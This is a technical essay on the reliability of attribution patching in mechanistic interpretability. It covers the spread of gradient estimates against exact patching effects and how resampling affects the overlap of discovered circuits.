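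Cancellation and saturation should affect an average over many prompts differently. Cancellation requires a close balance between two routes, which a different prompt can easily upset. Consistent with this, Kramár and colleagues found that their correction was less useful on averages than on single pairs. Saturation makes the estimate too small on every prompt where the head attends firmly to one word and the patch moves its attention elsewhere. If this happens on most prompts, the average is too small. If it happens on only some, the estimates also vary more between prompts, relative to their mean, than the exact effects do. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a component's errors tend to recur across prompts of the same task.

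Kramár and colleagues compared only the ranking of components, not the sizes of the estimated effects. They also did not count components whose scores were too high, because a researcher who later patches the top-ranked components would find those errors anyway. Their results therefore show how EAP can underestimate an effect, but provide little evidence about how often it overestimates one.

### The original check on EAP

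Syed and colleagues compared the sizes of estimated and exact effects when they introduced EAP. They used a small model on the docstring task, which involves completing the descriptions of function arguments in Python code, because patching every edge in GPT-2 small would have taken too much compute. The correlation between the estimates and the exact effects was fairly weak, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

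The slope doesn't support that conclusion by itself. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies a ratio of 1.02, meaning the exact effects and the estimates were spread about equally widely across edges. With such similar spreads, a weak correlation is enough to produce a slope near one half, even if the estimates are no larger than the exact effects overall. Regressing the estimates on the exact effects instead would give a slope of 0.27/0.531, or 0.51, and by the same reasoning one could conclude that EAP makes effects look half as large as they are.

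The evidence of overestimation is better for a few individual edges. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the highest EAP score and moved it gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The logit difference changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start exaggerated the full effect. The other outliers had similar curves, and the further examples in the appendix all start from the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the words and their positions at the input. Syed and colleagues suspect that a mixture of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model. If that explains the overestimation, it may not occur for connections between heads.

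The low R² is the more worrying result. Syed and colleagues averaged each edge's score over a set of prompt pairs, which should have reduced the errors that change from pair to pair. If an edge's score is still wrong after averaging, more data of the same kind may not correct it. Even so, EAP was better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits people had found by hand. This is possible because a method can rank most of the important edges near the top without estimating their effects accurately.

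### What "amplification" means

The original check used averages, so it doesn't show whether EAP makes an edge's score vary more between inputs. To test this in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed EAP scores alongside the exact effects described earlier, for both IOI and Greater-Than. The EAP scores generally had a lower mean and standard deviation than the exact effects, but their CV was consistently higher, often above 1 compared with about 0.5 for the exact effects.

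Relative to the mean, gradient-based estimators do "amplify this variance", as Méloux and colleagues write, but the absolute variance usually went down. Suppose an edge's exact effects have a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while its EAP scores have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The CV triples from 0.5 to 1.5, although the EAP scores are closer together than the exact effects.

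The CV goes up because the share of the effect that the estimates capture varies from pair to pair, which leaves the standard deviation large relative to the mean. If EAP shrank every effect by the same factor, the mean and the standard deviation would shrink together and the CV would stay the same. In the table above, the standard deviation rises from 0.125 to 0.242, which doesn't match the pattern in GPT-2 small, but a different pair of patches does match it. If $s$ falls from 5 to 0 on one prompt and from 3 to −3 on another, the exact effects are −0.493 and −0.905, and the estimates are −0.033 and −0.271. The mean falls from 0.70 to 0.15 in absolute value and the standard deviation from 0.21 to 0.12, but the CV rises from 0.29 to 0.78.

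The paper also inaccurately says that EAP introduces noise "on top of" the natural variance. If the error were unrelated to the exact effect, adding it could only increase the standard deviation. The standard deviation fell for most edges, so the errors must depend on the effects, and EAP probably misses more of an effect when the effect is large. In the last example, the error is −0.460 for the smaller effect and −0.634 for the larger one.

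The higher CV means that a researcher needs more pairs to estimate an average precisely. To bring the typical sampling error of an average down to 10% of its mean, a researcher needs 25 pairs if the CV is 0.5, 100 if it is 1, and 225 if it is 1.5. Méloux and colleagues describe a CV above 1 as a signal-to-noise ratio below 1 and consider it a serious obstacle to finding stable circuits. But that ratio applies to a single pair, and averaging over 100 pairs makes it ten times higher. For strong edges, the systematic error may be a bigger problem. With the illustrative numbers above, averaging over 10,000 pairs would still give an estimate very close to −0.1 for an edge whose population effect is −0.4.

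Some of the increase in CV may also come from edges with almost no effect, because EAP lowers the means, which can inflate the CV of these edges. Méloux and colleagues don't separate the thousands of such edges from those with a clear exact effect, so it's hard to know how much worse the CV gets for edges that might enter a circuit. Comparing the CVs only for edges with large exact means would answer this.

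### Why one study finds overestimation and the other underestimation

Syed and colleagues conclude that EAP's scores are about twice as large as they should be, while Méloux and colleagues find that they are generally too small. Given the regression argument, the evidence for a general overestimate is weak, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to. But the studies also differ in ways that could push the scores in opposite directions.

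The direction of patching can change the error of a gradient estimate, but it probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies patch in the same direction by their own definitions. If the patch in the sigmoid example goes from −2 to 4 instead of from 4 to −2, the estimate rises from 12% to 73% of the exact effect, because the sigmoid is steeper at −2 than at 4. Méloux and colleagues put corrupted values into a clean run, and they note that earlier studies, including the one that introduced EAP, commonly restore clean values in a corrupted run. However, the formula in Syed and colleagues also puts the corrupted value into a clean run.

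The method of averaging may explain part of it. Suppose an edge has an exact effect of −0.02 on each of two pairs, and EAP estimates −0.12 on one and +0.08 on the other. The plain average of the estimates is −0.02, which matches the exact effect. The average of their absolute values, which Syed and colleagues use for their scores, is 0.10, five times the exact magnitude. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling, so it tends to inflate the scores of weak edges. Méloux and colleagues divide by the absolute value of the mean when they compute the CV, which suggests that they average before taking absolute values.

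The choice of metric affects the accuracy of gradient estimates because a metric can add a nonlinear step at the end of the network. Greater-Than uses a difference of probabilities, so gradients underestimate effects when the prediction is confident, as in the sigmoid example. They overestimate effects when the starting point is on the steep part of the curve. If $s$ falls from 0 to −6, the exact effect is −0.498 and the estimate is −1.5. Kramár and colleagues point out that gradient estimates may do better with a logit difference, since it is linear in the final logits. But Méloux and colleagues describe the same pattern of low means and high CVs for IOI, where the metric is a logit difference, so the metric can't fully explain the pattern.

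That leaves the task and the model. The docstring model has only four layers and no MLP layers, so an edge's effect passes through fewer nonlinear steps than in GPT-2 small. The task seems to make a large difference too. Using the same metric, Zhang and Wang found errors of 15% to 22% in their five IOI tests and 42% to 69% in their five factual recall tests. But they corrupted the factual prompts with a random word and the IOI prompts with another name, so the larger errors may come from larger patches.

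Neither Syed and colleagues nor Méloux and colleagues vary these factors one at a time while comparing EAP with exact effects, so EAP may be biased in a different direction on a new task. The gradual patch that Syed and colleagues used on their outliers can show the direction of the error for a particular edge and pair. It takes ten patched runs with ten evenly spaced values of $t$. If the metric changes slowly at first and then quickly, EAP underestimates the effect, and if it changes quickly and then levels off, EAP overestimates it.

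## Splitting the observed spread into real variation and attribution error

In their abstract, Méloux and colleagues write that they "systematically decompose these sources of instability". For individual edges, however, they only compare the mean and standard deviation of the exact effects with those of the EAP scores, and they list the split into intrinsic variance and estimator variance as future work. This split doesn't require new theory, because medical statisticians routinely test a cheap instrument by measuring the same patients with both it and an accurate one, and the same calculations work for edges.

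### Why resampling estimated circuits can't separate the causes

Suppose an edge's EAP scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompt pairs. All of that spread would be real if the scores matched the edge's exact effects, but all of it would be attribution error if the exact effect were 1.0 on every pair. If two models differed in this way but had identical tables of EAP scores, they would also have identical bootstrap averages, rankings and circuits, because the bootstrap uses only those scores. More bootstrap draws would therefore not show whether the spread was real.

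Comparing the stability of two estimators also doesn't prove which has smaller errors. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the six pairs of circuits. Circuits from their method, CEAP, overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG. The real variation is the same for both methods, so any difference in overlap must come from the estimators. But an estimator that gave each edge the same wrong score on every prompt would have a Jaccard index of 1. Wu and colleagues found that the CEAP circuits were about as faithful as the others, which makes such an extreme case unlikely, but faithfulness doesn't measure the error on individual edges.

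A researcher can isolate the estimation noise of some methods by repeating the estimate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does this for KernelSHAP, which uses random sampling to score the input features of a model. It runs KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed network, so any change in the ranking of features must come from the sampling. Training new networks changed the rankings about eight times as much as rerunning KernelSHAP did. Repeating the estimate can't isolate EAP's error, because EAP makes the same error on every run.

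### Measuring both on the same pairs

A researcher can measure the attribution error only by comparing the exact effect with the gradient estimate for the same edge on the same prompt pair. Both calculations must use the same metric, patching direction and sign convention.

The two calculations produce tables with the same rows and columns. Subtracting the estimates from the exact effects, cell by cell, gives a table of the errors. Méloux and colleagues computed both exact effects and EAP scores for GPT-2 small, so they may have had only this subtraction left to do.

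An invented edge illustrates the calculations, with signs flipped so that a helpful edge has a positive effect. Its exact effects have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while its gradient estimates have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The correlation between the two across pairs is 0.8. The CV is 0.5 for the exact effects and 1.33 for the estimates, which matches the pattern in GPT-2 small, where EAP lowers the mean and the standard deviation but raises the CV.

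### Why the two variances don't add up

Write $\varepsilon_e = S_e - \hat{S}_e$ for the attribution error, which means that the estimate is $\hat{S}_e = S_e - \varepsilon_e$. The variance is the average squared deviation from the mean, and squaring a difference produces a cross term:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{S}_e) = \operatorname{Var}(S_e) + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_e) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(S_e, \varepsilon_e).$$

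The covariance is positive if the error tends to be above its average on the pairs where the exact effect is above its average. If the error and the exact effect were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and the observed variance would be the sum of their variances.

For the invented edge, the variance of the exact effects is 0.25 and that of the estimates is 0.16. The same rule, applied to the difference between exact effect and estimate, gives the variance of the error:

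$$0.25 + 0.16 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.09.$$

The error therefore has a standard deviation of 0.3. Putting its variance, 0.09, into the first equation gives a covariance that is also 0.09, so the full decomposition is $0.16 = 0.25 + 0.09 - 0.18$.

These numbers don't make sense as percentages, because real variation would account for 156% of the estimate's variance and attribution error for another 56%, while the covariance would remove 112%. Dividing the covariance term equally between the two sources would assign 100% to real variation and nothing to attribution error, even though the error varies considerably from pair to pair.

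Subtracting the exact variance from the estimated variance doesn't work either, because it gives −0.09 for this edge. Negative variance estimates also occur in properly designed studies, usually because of noise. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which separates AI models' preferences from the effects of the measuring instruments, sets such estimates to zero and reports that the design could not separate them from noise. For this edge, however, the difference is negative because the error depends on the exact effect, and more data would not change it. Setting it to zero would wrongly suggest that an estimator that misses 70% of the average effect has no error.

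The covariance must be positive whenever the estimates vary less than the exact effects, as EAP's generally did in GPT-2 small. One reason may be that the same nonlinear parts of the model affect both the exact effect and the error. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that an exact patching effect includes interactions with other components. These interactions scale with the distance between the clean and the patched activation, and almost disappear if the model is close to linear between them. EAP's error also disappears when the metric is linear along the patch. A large patch through a strongly nonlinear part of the model could therefore produce both an unusual exact effect and a large error, and the resulting variation couldn't sensibly be attributed to only one of them.

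The error variance depends on the correlation between exact effects and estimates as well as on their standard deviations. For the invented edge, it would be 0.01 if the correlation were 1, 0.41 if it were 0, and 0.81 if it were −1. Comparing the two spreads can show that EAP raises the CV, but calculating the correlation requires matched pairs.

### How much of the estimate tracks real variation

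A regression avoids the covariance problem. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts an edge's estimates from its exact effects:

$$\hat{S}_e = a + b\,S_e + u.$$

The residual $u$ is the part of the estimate that the line doesn't predict, and the fitting method makes it uncorrelated with the exact effect. The variance of the estimate is therefore the sum of $b^2\operatorname{Var}(S_e)$ and $\operatorname{Var}(u)$. The first term's share of the total equals the squared correlation between the estimate and the exact effect.

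The invented edge has a squared correlation of 0.64, so 64% of the variance in its estimates tracks real variation. The other 36% is scatter around the fitted line, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The line has an intercept of −0.34 and a slope of 0.64, so an increase of 1 in the exact effect raises the estimate by 0.64 on average. (The slope equals the squared correlation only because of the numbers chosen here.)

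When two instruments are compared, both often have measurement error, and error in the one on the horizontal axis makes the fitted line too flat. Exact effects have no such error, so they can go on that axis. Reversing the axes would instead show how well the estimate predicts the exact effect.

A high squared correlation does not mean the estimates are accurate. If every estimate were a tenth of the exact effect, the squared correlation would be 1, but each estimate would be off by 90%. The slope shows this kind of error. The invented edge has an error variance of 0.09. Of this, 0.032 comes from the slope being below 1, which makes the error grow with the exact effect, and the remaining 0.058 is scatter.

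A straight-line fit can also hide a curve or separate groups of prompts, so it's worth plotting the errors against the exact effects before trusting the percentages. Suppose the invented edge's prompts come equally from two templates. The exact effects average 0.6 in one template and 1.4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each. If the estimate is always −0.1 in the first template and 0.7 in the second, the overall means, standard deviations and correlation are exactly those given above. But a prompt's estimate depends only on its template, so it gives no information about the variation within that template. A researcher with several templates should therefore repeat the regression within each one.

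### The error that more data can't remove

The variance decomposition ignores the average error, which may be the bigger problem for many edges. The invented edge has a systematic error of $1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$. The input-dependent error is the variation around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of pairs have an error between 0.11 and 1.29. Medical statisticians call such a range the limits of agreement and use it to describe how far two instruments' measurements of the same patient typically differ.

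With 100 pairs, the mean estimate has a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{100} = 0.04$. A 95% confidence interval around 0.3 therefore runs from 0.22 to 0.38, far below the population effect of 1.0.

For an average over $n$ pairs, the expected squared distance from the population effect is

$$0.7^2 + \frac{0.4^2}{n}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows, so the typical error never falls below 0.7. An exact measurement on a single pair would typically be off by 0.5. For this edge, patching one randomly chosen pair is therefore typically more accurate than averaging gradient estimates over a million pairs.

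Measuring the systematic error takes relatively few pairs if the researcher uses the same pairs for both methods. With 100 pairs, the average error has a standard error of 0.03. If the exact effects and the estimates came from separate sets of 100 pairs, the standard error would be 0.064, and each set would need about 4.6 times as many pairs to reach 0.03. Using the same pairs helps because the exact effect and the estimate tend to rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, and much of this shared variation cancels in the difference.

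A systematic error is specific to one edge, one set of prompts and one way of making corrupted prompts, so an error measured on short sentences may differ on long ones. However, Zhang and colleagues found that a component's errors tend to recur across prompts within a single task, so large systematic errors are probably common.

### From one edge to the ranking

A large systematic error doesn't necessarily change the circuit. If EAP reduces every edge's average to 30% of its true value, the edges stay in the same order, and a rule that keeps the top 20 selects the same 20. A rule that keeps every edge above 0.5 would still drop the invented edge. But suppose another edge has a population effect of 0.6 and connects directly to the final output, where EAP is usually more accurate. If EAP estimates that effect correctly, the edge ranks above the invented one, which has a larger true effect but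 a score of only 0.3.

A constant shift in the scores is worse than a common factor because it can change how edges rank by absolute value. If EAP scores were too low by 0.7 for every edge, an edge with no effect would score −0.7 and rank above the invented edge. The errors on real components are not identical, but they can be mostly in one direction. Zhang and colleagues averaged the errors of attention heads over many prompts in two models and three tasks. The size of the average signed error across heads was 81% to 96% of the average absolute error, so errors with opposite signs cancelled very little.

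The researcher therefore also needs to compare across edges. They average each edge's exact effects and its estimates over the same prompt pairs, then compare the two rankings of edges. This correlation is separate from the one for the invented edge, which was computed across prompt pairs. An estimator could rank the edges perfectly on average while missing all the variation between prompts, or capture that variation while ranking the edges wrongly.

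The agreement between exact and estimated effects across components can differ greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two for layers in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, where it was not statistically significant. Validating the gradient method on GR00T N1.7 would therefore not have revealed that it fails on π0.5.

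If both sets of scores have the same spread across components, these correlations can also be read as variance components. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* divides the variance that depends on the instrument by the sum of that variance and the variance all instruments share. For two instruments with equal spread, this share is 1 minus the correlation. After rescaling, it is about 0.05 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.91 for π0.5, so the differences between layers' scores in π0.5 depend almost entirely on the method. For the original test of EAP on the docstring task, where the correlation was 0.52, the share is 0.48. Without rescaling, shrinking all of one method's scores by the same factor would count as disagreement, even though it doesn't change the ranking.

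Two methods can correlate very highly and still rank heads very differently. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared the two methods across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B and found a correlation of 0.983, but a Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, of 0.60. A few heads with large effects can dominate the ordinary correlation, while the Spearman correlation gives equal weight to the many heads close to zero, whose order hardly matters. The top 20 heads overlapped by 95% and the top 150 by 91%, so the estimates worked well for choosing a small set of heads in this model.

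Zhang and Wang report another rank measure, Kendall's τ, with values from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall. If there are no ties, the estimates put two randomly chosen heads in the right order 68% and 86% of the time, respectively. Agreement on the most important heads again depended on the task. In GPT-2, the estimates recovered 95% of the top 20 heads for IOI, but only 70% of the top five for Greater-Than.

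The best check for circuit discovery is probably the overlap, at the planned circuit size, between the circuit selected from the exact averages and the one selected from the estimates. The researcher applies the same selection rule to both and lists the edges that appear in only one circuit. Rank correlations over all edges are useful mainly as a supplement, since thousands of negligible edges can make a good estimator look bad.

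### Which edges and pairs to measure

A researcher can sort all edges by the absolute value of their estimates and sample from each part of the list, instead of taking half the sample from the top and half at random. For GPT-2 small, a sample of 600 might consist of the top 100 edges, 150 of the next 900, 150 of the next 9,000 and 200 of the remaining 22,491. Averages over all edges then need weights, because each edge sampled from the last group represents about 112 edges and each of the top 100 represents only itself.

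We can also use the last group to estimate how many important edges the attribution estimates miss. If 2 of its 200 sampled edges have exact effects large enough for the circuit, the best estimate is that 225 edges in the whole group do, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27 to 800. That range is wide, but even its low end would mean that patching only the top edges misses part of the mechanism.

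Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that the largest estimates are unrepresentative. In one control experiment, they measured the exact effects of the neurons with the largest estimates and used the typical error to correct the estimates for all the others. This made the overall results worse in eight of nine settings. Their method instead sorts the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimated effects and samples equally from each. In one model, Gemma-2-9B, a uniform random sample worked about as well. But they were looking for the typical error of an unmeasured neuron, which is easier to find than a few large errors.

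Ideally, the researcher ranks the edges on one set of pairs and measures the errors on another. Some edges rank high partly because their estimates happened to be too high on the first set, so measuring errors on that set would make EAP appear to overestimate more than it does on new prompts.

Every percentage from the decomposition needs a confidence interval. To calculate one, the researcher resamples whole prompt pairs with replacement, keeping each pair's exact effects and estimates for all edges together, and repeats the full calculation on each resample. Resampling exact effects and estimates separately would destroy the correlation between them. Resampling each edge separately could make intervals for averages over edges too narrow, because it would ignore that some prompts produce weak effects across all edges. If each clean prompt has several corrupted partners, the researcher should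 resample clean prompts and keep their partners with them.

These intervals can be wide. If the invented edge's effects and estimates are roughly normally distributed, the interval for its 64% runs from 51% to 74% with 100 pairs and from 31% to 84% with 20. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives a more extreme example from AI model evaluation. Using only five models, it estimated a coefficient of 0.251 for how well differences between models would carry over to other tests, with a bootstrap interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

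With very few prompt pairs, an estimate that doesn't track the real variation can still appear to capture some of it. If a researcher shuffles an edge's estimates between prompt pairs, the expected squared correlation is $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ pairs, which is about 1% for 100 pairs but 11% for 10.

Relative errors, like the CV, are misleading near zero, so errors should be reported in the metric's units. Zhang and Wang likewise recommend absolute error bounds when the estimate is near zero. Averaging the ratio of estimated to exact effect over individual pairs has the same problem, even for an edge with a large mean effect.

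### What to do with the result

In the table below, an edge's exact effects or estimates are stable if new samples of the planned size would give nearly the same average. The closer the edge is to the selection threshold, the smaller the differences must be. The invented edge belongs in the last row if 100 pairs aren't enough to settle its rank, and its squared correlation of 0.64 suggests that both causes of the spread matter. But its systematic error of 0.7 is a more urgent problem than either.

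When the exact effects are unstable, a better estimator can't remove the variation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest looking at interactions with other components, whose size and sign can indicate that a causal conclusion depends on the prompt. Stable estimates can also mislead, since an estimator that returns about 0.3 on every pair would produce very stable circuits even if the exact effect ranged from 0 to 2.

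| Exact effects | Gradient estimates | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Little input-dependent error, but possibly a large systematic one | Check the average error and the ranking. Use the estimates if the ranking holds, and patch the leading edges if it doesn't. |
| Stable | Unstable | Input-dependent attribution error | Use a better estimator or patch the edge. More pairs steady the average but leave the systematic error. |
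| Unstable | Stable | The estimator misses real variation | Don't treat the stable circuit as evidence of a stable mechanism. Look for groups of prompts in the exact effects. |
| Unstable | Unstable | Real variation, attribution error or both | Check the squared correlation. If it is high, group the prompts or add more pairs. If it is low, improve the estimator first. Check the systematic error in both cases. |

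## Tracing the spread of scores through to the choice of edges

An edge's scores can vary widely between prompt pairs without changing the circuit, because selection uses only the averages. For an average over $n$ pairs, the ratio of the mean to its standard error is

$$\frac{|\text{mean}|}{\text{standard deviation}/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\mathrm{CV}}.$$

The invented edge's gradient estimates have a mean of 0.30 and a CV of 1.33, so this ratio is 0.75 for a single pair and 7.5 for 100 pairs. About 178 pairs are needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of the mean.

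### The gap to the next edge

Whether a 10% error is small enough depends on the scores of the other edges. Suppose the circuit has room for one more edge, and the choice is between the invented edge and a second edge whose estimates average 0.28. Suppose also that the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.4 across pairs. With 100 pairs, the average difference has a standard error of 0.04, twice the true gap of 0.02, so the second edge scores higher in about 31% of samples. With 2,500 pairs, this happens in only 0.6% of samples. If the second edge's mean were 0.20, the gap would be five times as wide, and 100 pairs would be enough to reach the same 0.6%.

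This risk depends on the correlation between the two edges' scores as well as on their CVs. If both edges have a standard deviation of 0.4, a correlation of 0.5 gives their difference the standard deviation of 0.4 used above. The rival would score higher in 36% of samples with no correlation, and in 13% with a correlation of 0.9. Some prompts produce weak effects across all edges, so positive correlations are probably common. A researcher who has kept the full table of scores can subtract one edge's row from the other's and calculate the standard deviation of the difference directly.

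Gradient estimates can also narrow the gap between the two edges' average scores. Suppose the exact effects of the edges average 1.0 and 0.6, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs. Exact patching on 25 pairs would then rank the edges in the wrong order in about one sample in 30,000. EAP's systematic error is the same in every sample, but it makes the ranking unstable here because it gives two clearly different edges nearly the same score.

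### From one swap to a different circuit

In practice, several edges usually lie close to the threshold. Suppose there is one edge for every 0.01 of average score in this region, and each average has a standard error of 0.04. If $p$ is the probability that an edge passes the threshold in one sample, the probability that it passes in a first sample but not in a second is $p(1-p)$. Adding this up over all the edges near the threshold gives

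$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{\text{spacing}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} = \frac{0.04}{0.01} \times 0.56 \approx 2.3.$$

Each of the two 20-edge circuits contains about 2.3 edges that the other lacks, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.80. Four times as many pairs would halve the standard error and raise the index to 0.89. The edges that appear in some samples but not others are mostly near the threshold, while edges far above it appear in nearly every sample.

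Removing dead ends can make the difference larger. If the only edge into a component drops out, all the edges leaving that component go too, even if their scores are far above the threshold.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) provides some direct evidence, from vision transformers, that more data makes selection more stable. For each class of image, it found 20 circuits from samples of 8 images, another 20 from samples of 16, and so on up to 128. The average Jaccard index rose with every increase in sample size.

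### What resampling did to circuits in language models

Méloux and colleagues ran circuit discovery with EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, on new datasets generated for the same tasks, and on paraphrased prompts. The average Jaccard index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases.

These averages hide large differences between models and tasks. In the table, edge counts are for the original data without resampling, and lower circuit error is better.

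| Task | Model | Edges | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
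| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The paraphrase average covers five combinations of model and task, while the bootstrap and new-dataset averages cover eight, because Méloux and colleagues considered the SVA prompts too simple to paraphrase. On the five shared combinations, the averages are about 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The SVA circuits, one of which has a single edge, raise the bootstrap average over all eight combinations and make the bootstrap result look better than it is.

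The same omission affects circuit error. The average error is 0.30 for new datasets and 0.15 for paraphrases, but almost all of this gap comes from SVA, which has by far the highest errors in the Llama models. Without SVA, the average for new datasets is 0.16.

### Why the bootstrap looks worse than new data

The overlap was higher for new datasets than for bootstrap datasets in seven of the eight combinations, and equal for the single-edge circuit. Méloux and colleagues conclude from the low bootstrap overlap that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the data sample, but this sensitivity cannot fully explain the low overlap. If it did, new datasets should give an equally low overlap. Although a bootstrap dataset contains fewer distinct pairs than the original, its average varies around the original average by almost exactly as much as the average of a fresh sample of the same size varies around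 the population mean. New datasets could also differ slightly in their distribution, which would lower their overlap further.

One possible reason is that the new datasets were larger. Méloux and colleagues don't state the sizes of their datasets, but it's possible to estimate the difference this would require. If two circuits have the same number of edges and a Jaccard index of $J$, the share of edges that differs is

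$$\frac{1 - J}{1 + J}.$$

This share is 40% for an index of 0.43 and 14% for an index of 0.75. If the share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, as in the calculation above, the new datasets would have to be about eight times as large as the original ones to reduce it from 40% to 14%.

Size alone probably doesn't explain the circuit errors, however. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the error is 0.66 under the bootstrap and only 0.15 with new datasets. The circuit from the original data, without any resampling, has an error of 0.65, so the bootstrap isn't the cause of the high error. For GPT-2 small, the error is 0.11 with both the bootstrap and the original data, compared with 0.03 for new datasets. So the original IOI data seem to differ from the newly generated data in some way that affects the circuits, perhaps in their templates or in how the corrupted prompts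 were made.

The KL divergence between circuit and model makes the comparison more puzzling. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the KL divergence is 38 times higher with new datasets than under the bootstrap, while circuit error is lower, even though Méloux and colleagues write that the two are highly correlated in all their experiments.

The bootstrap overlap is still a useful measure of how much a circuit from those original datasets depends on the sample. It would rise with more pairs, so it isn't a general property of EAP-IG. The comparison with new datasets doesn't isolate the effect of resampling.

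The bootstrap can also understate the uncertainty about an individual edge, because it treats the original sample as the whole population. In the example with means of 0.30 and 0.28, the observed gap in one sample of 100 pairs could easily be 0.06 instead of 0.02. Bootstrap datasets drawn from that sample would reverse the order only about 7% of the time, although fresh samples from the population would reverse it 31% of the time.

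### How circuit size drives the Jaccard index

The circuits that Méloux and colleagues report for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct have between 3 and 33 edges, depending on the setting. Replacing a single edge lowers the index to 0.82 in a circuit of 10 edges and to 0.50 in a circuit of three. The values in the table are easier to compare as numbers of edges. The bootstrap value of 0.67 for GPT-2 small on IOI means that about 4 of 20 edges differ, and the value of 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B means that about 3 of 7 differ.

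The average also poorly represents a typical pair of circuits when the circuits are this small. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the index has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs must be nearly identical while others share almost nothing.

The circuit for SVA in GPT-2 small is perfectly stable for a different reason: it has only one edge, so it stays the same as long as that edge ranks first. Its score of 1.00 shows that the edge is far enough ahead of the others to stay first, but does not measure whether the ranking of the next 20 is stable. Without this score, the overall bootstrap average falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

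When two circuits differ in size, the index can't exceed the size of the smaller one divided by that of the larger. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, one estimator gave a circuit of 448 edges, and its index with the 7-edge reference circuit was 0.016. This is the maximum for circuits of these sizes (7/448), so the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one. The two settings differ in how many edges they keep, and the index can't distinguish this from a difference in which edges matter.

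Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by plotting the index against the number of edges admitted, so that they compare circuits under the same edge budget. They plot each template separately because they find that circuits differ between templates.

Some of the small circuits don't even reproduce the model's behaviour. Under the bootstrap, the IOI and SVA circuits in both Llama models give a different answer from the full model on 66% to 80% of inputs. Researchers would normally add edges until a circuit worked. Most of the instability measured in these cases therefore concerns circuits that nobody should publish, and larger circuits built from the same scores could be more or less stable. Stability also doesn't imply faithfulness, since the SVA circuits have an overlap of 0.66 to 0.69 despite having the highest errors in the table.

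### A more stable circuit in the same model

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) also used EAP-IG but found much higher overlaps. It studied how models predict whether a sentence should continue with a living agent or an inanimate cause. "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a word such as "doctor", and the corrupted prompt "The victim was blinded by the" with one such as "light". The metric is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

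They repeated the discovery with three random seeds, each selecting a different set of 500 prompt pairs. The circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.8 and 1.0 in all four models they tested, including GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues got 0.67 for GPT-2 small on IOI with bootstrap resampling.

Part of the difference may come from circuit size. Punzo and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 85%, which ranged from 1,342 connections in GPT-2 small to 16,806 in Llama 3.2 3B. At these sizes, swapping a few connections hardly changes the index. In a circuit of 1,342 connections, an index of 0.8 means about 150 differ. But size can't be the only reason, because the reported range seems to cover every size they tried, starting at 30 connections, where an index of 0.8 means only about three differ.

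The overlap isn't a result of chance either. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, gives a formula for the overlap expected by chance. Two random circuits with $k$ edges each, from a model with $|E|$ edges, have an expected index of about

$$\frac{k}{2|E| - k}.$$

The largest circuits that Punzo and colleagues found, relative to model size, contain about 13% of the model's connections. Two random circuits of that size would have an index of only 0.07.

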